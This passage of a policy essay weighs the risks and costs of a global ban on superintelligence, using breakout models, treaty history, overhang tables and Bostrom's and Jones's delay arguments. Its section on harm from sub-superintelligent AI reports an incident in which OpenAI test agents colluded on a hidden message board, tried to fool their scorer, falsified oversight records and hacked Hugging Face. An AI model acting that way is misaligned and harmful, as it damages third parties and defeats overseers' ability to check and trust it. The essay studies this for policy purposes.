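On these assumptions, a 30-year ban removes about three-quarters of the risk during those years, whatever q is. But the risk falls by less than 4 percentage points for someone who puts q at 5 percent, and by 37 points for someone who puts it at 50 percent.

The weakest assumption is that h stays constant. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips while they comply, so their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that waits two years needs less than six. The other side then has less time to react, so inspectors have to watch more closely, which costs more. With the costs Gan assumes, after about 19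 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to at least one country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. The inputs are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove its cause.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret projects. Its Plan A would rely on a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the project estimates inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If so, h would be very low at first and rise later.

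Alexander worries more that the deal would collapse. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 79 percent chance of collapsing within 30 years. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have lasted longer, at 51 and 29 years, although members cheated on both. A collapse would let everyone start racing again to build a superintelligence, though it wouldn't produce one by itself.

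A secret project could also lead another government to break out of the ban openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They could choose to end the agreement because of a suspicion that turns out to be false.

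The remaining risk depends heavily on whether detection improves faster than evasion. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons proliferation* simulates this contest in the case of nuclear weapons and warns that detection may stop being enough unless governments also control the technologies that help a state cheat. Small yearly changes in risk add up over decades. If h, the annual chance of a breakout, starts at 1 percent and rises by a twentieth of its value each year, the chance of a breakout within 30 years is 49 percent. If h falls by a twentieth each year instead, the chance is 15 percent.

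### Would less careful people build it instead?

A ban may change who builds superintelligence as well as whether anyone does. Law-abiding companies would stop, leaving the work to people willing to break the law. A secret project can't ask outside experts to check its work. If only one country adopts a ban, its foreign rivals could legally continue. An exemption for national security would move the work into the armed forces, which publish less about their mistakes than companies do.

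In Gan's model, restraint by one country can backfire. A monthly cap on risk makes the leading country's AI safer but raises the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up with highly capable AI of its own. However, Gan assumes that the follower learns only half as much as the leader from each month of safety research, so the result depends partly on the follower being less careful.

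A global ban would be worse than no ban only if a cheater were much more reckless than the companies that would otherwise build superintelligence legally. If the chance of a breakout over 30 years is 26 percent, the cheater's system would have to be more than 3.8 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a legally built one. If a legally built system had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the cheater's would need a chance above 19 percent, which is easy to imagine. If that chance were 50 percent for a legally built system, the ban would be safer however reckless the cheater was, because the risk under the ban would be only 26 percent even if every breakout caused a catastrophe.

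One objection to a ban is that it would displace development to less careful projects. This objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a global one. Legal developers aren't especially careful when they are racing, as the model in "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.) shows. A secret project with few chips might have no close rival and could take its time, although fear of discovery would push it to hurry. The objection is most persuasive to people who already think the danger is small.

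### Harm from AI below the line

Some danger comes from training stronger AI, whose properties nobody yet knows, and some comes from using AI at a given level of ability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats these separately because a pause, while it lasts, stops the danger from new training but not the harm that existing systems can do every month they run.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what such harm can look like. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents,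 each supposedly cut off from the others, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks.

Many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. They found that a shared store of software packages contained traces of other agents, and one used the store to set up a message board. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject codes obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

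The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site on the open internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets, gained the ability to run commands on the company's servers, and moved deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during that period quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

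The agents' cooperation and their falsification of records both matter for a ban. Together, the agents achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could use the results. The agents also learned to falsify the records that people use to check on them. The investigators found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed.

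Wijk and colleagues had good access, including over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". It was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that AI well below superintelligence can organise a serious crime without anyone asking it to.

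Whether a ban would prevent the next such attack depends on which systems it prohibits. The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw these agents, but the 2025 statement and MIRI's draft would let companies keep running them. Under those two proposals, the danger could grow even if the models didn't improve, since more chips can run more agents.

Safety research can lower the risk. If permitted AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance over 30 years is about 30 percent. In the scenario Gan uses, each year of safety research cuts the monthly risk to 36 percent of its previous level, which brings the 30-year total down to about 1 percent. Researchers probably couldn't keep up that pace for decades, but the potential reduction is large enough to be a good reason to fund safety work during a ban instead of treating the ban as a substitute for it.

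### A sudden jump when the ban ends

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a hypothetical ban that stops all progress in AI's abilities for five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with far more computing power than before, and AI may improve extremely fast. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Ideas for better training methods can accumulate in the same way if people keep working on them.

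The table shows how large an overhang could become in five years. It uses Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months and the MIRI drafters' figure of threefold yearly progress in training methods. "Slowed" means research advances at a tenth of its usual rate.

| During the halt | Growth in computing power | Gain from better methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue | 1,024 times | 243 times | About 249,000 times |
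| Chips continue, research slowed | 1,024 times | 1.7 times | About 1,800 times |
| No new chips, research continues | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| No new chips, research slowed | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

After a halt, developers could skip generations of models that would otherwise have arrived over five years, and people would lose the chance to learn from each one before the next. If the treaty collapsed in a crisis, the jump might come during that crisis, before anyone had prepared for it.

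Controls on chips and research would make the overhang much smaller, as the last row shows. MIRI's draft restricts research and the design of better chips but lets factories keep making existing kinds, so the overhang would probably be between 1.7 and 1,800 times. Where it falls in that range depends heavily on how many chips the factories make.

Researchers disagree about whether chip controls alone would also slow research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing for experiments as the main input to better methods, so scarcer chips would slow improvements in methods too. In its main example, a slowdown in computing delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. Both dates now look late, since at the pace METR reports this could happen in 2027, but the model's point about scarce chips doesn't depend on the dates.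 *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined which past innovations would have been possible under various limits on computing, and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically. Its approach is closer to direct evidence, and it suggests that under a treaty without research restrictions, developers would accumulate a large stock of better methods that could be used if the chip limits failed.

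Plan A would deliberately let the number of chips grow while holding back better methods. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that this is like stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. The chips could help with safety research, but they would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's answer includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips, but this has the usual weakness of threats between nuclear powers.

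The risk also depends on how a ban ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether governments would lift the limits suddenly or gradually, and whether a laboratory that resumed work would catch up to where it would have been or continue at its old speed. If governments raised the limit in small steps, people could study each new generation. Extra chips might then be useful. Gan calculates that a laboratory that started a year late would have four times as much computing power, so it could repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half and spend the difference on safety. But a competitive company would do this only if someone stopped it from going faster. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example, so there is little past experience to go on.

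The danger after a ban also depends on what researchers learn while it lasts. If q is 50 percent now and hasn't changed when governments lift the ban, the ban has only postponed the risk. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research would do badly during a pause, because earlier theoretical work, done without powerful models to study, taught researchers little about aligning modern AI. This is less of a concern for a ban adopted now, since researchers could keep studying the models of 2026, though nothing more capable.

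### What the parts might add up to

The remaining parts are harder to model. The chance that enforcement starts a nuclear war depends on which governments resist and how others respond. Other catastrophes matter more the longer a ban lasts. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (artificial bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), and thinks advanced AI could protect people from some of them. He expects that, as safety research reduces the danger from AI, further delay will eventually do more harm than good, after decades rather than centuries.

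The Metaculus forecast implies about a 2 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI, or roughly 0.8 percent over 30 years if the risk is spread evenly. The table combines this figure with invented ones for the other parts of the risk. It assumes that governments lift the ban after 30 years, that someone then builds superintelligence, and that safety research has by then cut q to a fifth of its present value.

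| Source of catastrophe | If q is 5% today | If q is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, at 1% a year | 1.3% | 13% |
| Permitted AI | 1% | 1% |
| War caused by enforcement | 1% | 1% |
| Superintelligence after the ban | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Other catastrophes | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total with a ban | About 5% | About 23% |
| Superintelligence without a ban | 5% | 50% |

If q is 5 percent, the ban barely reduces the total risk of catastrophe, because the risks it leaves or creates are as large as the one it reduces. If q is 50 percent, the ban cuts the total risk by more than half. This comparison slightly understates the ban's benefit, because a world without a ban also faces risks from weaker AI, wars and pandemics until superintelligence arrives.

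The totals are very sensitive to h, the annual chance of a breakout. With q at 50 percent, lowering h to 0.1 percent would bring the total down to about 14 percent, while raising it to 5 percent would bring the total up to about 44 percent. Experts disagree widely about q, but they have answered surveys about it. There is no comparable body of estimates for h, and no past ban on superintelligence to learn from. No one has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger, either.

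Experience would improve these estimates only slowly. Even after 30 years without a breakout, governments could say with 95 percent confidence only that the annual chance of one was below about 9.5 percent. They also could not be sure that nobody was close to succeeding in secret.

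## What would a ban give up, and what new risks would it create?

A ban on superintelligence would do some harm even if nobody broke it. People would lose any benefits superintelligence could have brought them, and governments would need new powers to enforce the ban. Risk-risk analysis is a method for weighing such harms against the danger a measure is meant to reduce.

Graham and Wiener set out the method in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The "target risk" is the danger that a regulator wants to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is any danger that the measure creates or increases. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) gives the example of American airbags. By 1997 they had saved about 1,500 drivers and killed 19, while on the passenger side they had saved 164 people and killed 32 children.

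*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, lists the book's four types of countervailing risk. The last column applies them to a superintelligence ban.

| Type | Meaning | Example under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | The target risk returns by another route | A secret, less careful project builds superintelligence |
| Substitution | A different danger replaces it | People die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured |
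| Transfer | The same danger falls on other people | A later generation faces the risk when the ban ends |
| Transformation | A different danger falls on other people | A government uses chip inspectors to harass its critics |

Wiener advises regulators to maximize the difference between the risk a measure removes and the risk it adds, which means considering side effects without rejecting every measure that has them. The best option reduces both risks, as an airbag that adjusts to the passenger's size does. Regulators often miss countervailing risks because these are outside their job or affect people with no voice in the decision. An agency responsible for counting chips, for example, would have no reason to estimate how many cancer patients better AI might have saved.

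### What people hope to gain

The largest claimed benefits are medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence on humanity's side could cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health. There is good evidence that AI can speed up parts of medical research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and in 2025 a lung drug designed with AI showed promise in a trial of 71 patients. There is no comparable evidence that ageing can be ended. No treatment has reversed it in people, and nobody is known to have lived past 122.

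Economists have a plausible account of how AI could speed up growth. New ideas drive growth in rich countries, and if machines could produce ideas, the number of human researchers would no longer limit growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses growth of 10 percent a year as an optimistic case, but that is five times the American average of the past 150 years. No country at the technological frontier has sustained such a rate. China grew almost that fast for three decades, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had.

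Superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that only a "good" superintelligence could stop a bad one. This claim has the least evidence behind it. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that some weapons may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools for a while. A defensive superintelligence would also have to be controllable.

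### The price of a year's delay

Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) puts deaths in 2024 at 62.39 million, and Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) puts the world population at about 8.2 billion. A year's delay would therefore mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.76 percent of humanity. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.

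That threshold is slightly too high, because the 62 million would survive only if superintelligence went well. If the chance of extinction is still 50 percent after the delay, half of them on average would have died anyway, so the delay only has to cut the risk by 0.38 percentage points.

The next table shows how the threshold changes with the length of the delay and the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent. It leaves out the small correction above.

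| Delay | Prevents all deaths | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.38 points | 0.08 points |
| 10 years | 7.3 points | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 years | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| 50 years | 32 points | 16 points | 3.2 points |

The benefit of a delay is limited by how much risk there is to remove. If there is a 5 percent risk today that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a safe one would end all deaths, then a delay of more than about seven years would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk entirely. At 50 percent, a delay of several decades could be worthwhile. The table understates the number of deaths during the longest delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

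It also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, so someone who thinks life after about 70 adds little would see much less harm in delay. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, partly because old age would be far more appealing in a young body. A view that gives priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

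### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting is dangerous too, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy if

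(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, x would have to be below 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is how fast the risk falls. This table shows the best delay according to that formula.

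| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Delaying superintelligence is usually pointless if safety research progresses slowly, and a long delay is unnecessary if it progresses quickly. Gan similarly finds that if safety research achieves nothing during a pause, the pause only prolongs people's exposure to existing AI.

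The delays in the table are too short, however. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual 0.76 percent. The actual rate is lower because most people are still young and will mostly die decades from now. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent under Bostrom's death rate, but about 6 percent under the actual one. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent today should therefore wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

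Caring less about the distant future favours waiting, because most of the extra 1,400 years are far off. So does risk aversion, while a much better quality of life after the launch favours speed. Bostrom finds that modest delays are still generally preferable under each of these assumptions.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once people have a finished AGI to test. The best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban adopted now would stop developers before they built an AGI, so researchers would miss the most productive period for safety work. MIRI's drafters think waiting until then to stop is reckless, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous.

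In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and what people actually want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The 2025 statement's demand for strong public support is similar.

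In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. The paper also doesn't endorse any policy. So it would be a mistake to quote the 97 percent figure as an acceptable risk.

### When future people count

Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion 23 years earlier in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many people could live among the stars if technology allowed it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed.

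This supports caution more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By that measure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. If only people now alive count, the reduction must be more than seven million times as large.

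The result depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who might exist, with little or no discount for how far in the future they live. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring people into existence can reject that result. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has to give more weight to speed, and he worked out that case in 2026.

Humanity could go extinct from other causes while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept an AI risk of a few percent. The Metaculus forecast implies that causes other than AI add about 0.03 percent a year to the risk of extinction or near-extinction. If superintelligence would remove this non-AI risk and safety research cut the AI risk by 10 percent a year, it would be best to wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 0.3 percent.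 If research cut the AI risk by only 1 percent a year, it would be best to stop waiting at about 2.6 percent, which is close to Binder's result.

Governments can justify spending heavily on safety without appealing to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democracies can't base policy on concern for the distant future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

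### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones's 2023 paper weighs the risk of extinction from AI against higher living standards. In the first model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is about 12 percent and they should switch it off at once. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

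As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. How long they should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

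In the second model, people choose between gambling on AI once and never using it. This table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but notes that many people would consider extinction worse. If it is worse, the acceptable risks would be lower.

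Jones and Bostrom both find that the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on medicine. If superintelligence made people rich without helping them live much longer, the survey's median estimate of 5 percent would be about the highest risk worth taking in Jones's model at γ = 2.

### Could weaker AI deliver the benefits?

Supporters of a ban reply that much of the medical benefit can be had without superintelligence. AI that falls well short of superintelligence refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. A few years earlier, many people would have expected such results only from a machine that surpassed humans at nearly everything.

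If weaker AI could provide the same medical benefits as superintelligence, there would be less reason to risk extinction. In Jones's model, with 10 percent growth and relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, a superintelligence that halves the death rate justifies a 29 percent risk of extinction. If weaker AI could halve the death rate, superintelligence would add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4 percent. Bostrom argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now.

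Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a trial of an anti-ageing drug may take decades to show whether patients live longer. Superintelligence would face the same delay unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that regulators no longer required trials. Solving hard problems in biology may also require abilities that only superintelligence would have. The mathematical results show that AI below superintelligence can make important discoveries, but they are weak evidence about how soon such AI could save lives on a large scale.

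Which AI remains available also depends on the ban. The AI behind the mathematical results is far more general than AlphaFold. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, but its drafters admit that it gives up beneficial abilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. The Sanders and Casar bill could also outlaw many existing models, and its critics in the technology industry object to this. A ban covering only Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would leave more room for medical AI and come closest to Wiener's ideal of reducing both risks at once.

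### Temporary and permanent bans

A conditional ban postpones the benefits of superintelligence, while a permanent ban gives them up forever. Bostrom's 97 percent and the figures in Jones's table come from comparing a launch with never using the technology, so they test a permanent ban and don't show that a ban of five or ten years would be a mistake. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk.

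For people who care about the distant future, a permanent ban would be far worse than a temporary one. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implies that a delay of a thousand years would lose almost none of the future's value. But Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If people could never settle the stars without superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would be such a catastrophe. A conditional ban with a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. However, a later generation could repeal a ban, whereas extinction is irreversible.

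For someone aged 80, on the other hand, there is little difference between a 20-year ban and a permanent one.

A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time a planned launch date arrives, leaders who are neither old nor sick may prefer to wait a little longer. Competition between countries would normally end the delays, but a well-enforced global treaty would remove that competition. Bostrom thinks the danger is greater if a ban comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons.

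Scientists have managed a temporary halt before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on rules for resuming the work, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. But the biologists could test the risks in small experiments, which researchers can't safely do with superintelligence.

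### Research freedom, surveillance and state power

Restrictions on research can last a long time because they block the evidence that would justify lifting them. In 1970 the United States put LSD and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in its strictest legal category. Trials with patients almost stopped for decades, although in 2018 the Food and Drug Administration judged psilocybin promising enough as a treatment for depression to speed up its review. MIRI's drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but expect them to be fairly broad within AI. A researcher who wanted to show that a new method was safe might need permission from the officials who had banned it.

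Enforcement would also give governments more power over people. Under the draft, officials would register chips, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers, and a government could misuse each of these powers. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Exempting the armed forces from the ban would increase the risk that someone would use military AI in a coup. A suspected violation could also lead to war.

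MIRI's drafters accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule but say that the present course creates far more. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world and could become impossible to remove. A ban would give everyone else time to design institutions that prevent this. The drafters also suggest limiting the agreement's new powers through narrow laws, transparency and control by several governments.

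The range of one to ten people is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound, though limited. People can still limit the powers of a government that monitors chips. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended the practice. People might be unable to limit the powers of a ruler with an obedient superintelligence.

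However, the argument assumes that someone can make a superintelligence obey, which MIRI considers unlikely. Nobody would gain power from a superintelligence that nobody could control, so the argument matters most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. The argument also compares the treaty only with a largely unsupervised race. Licensed development under outside control might concentrate power less than a race and require less surveillance than a global ban. The treaty would also concentrate some power, since Washington and Beijing would control the rules and could later decide who builds superintelligence.

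Enforcement would be more intrusive if it started after dangerous models existed, because inspectors would then also have to monitor what people use AI for. An early ban would therefore threaten privacy less, but people would also start forgoing the benefits sooner.
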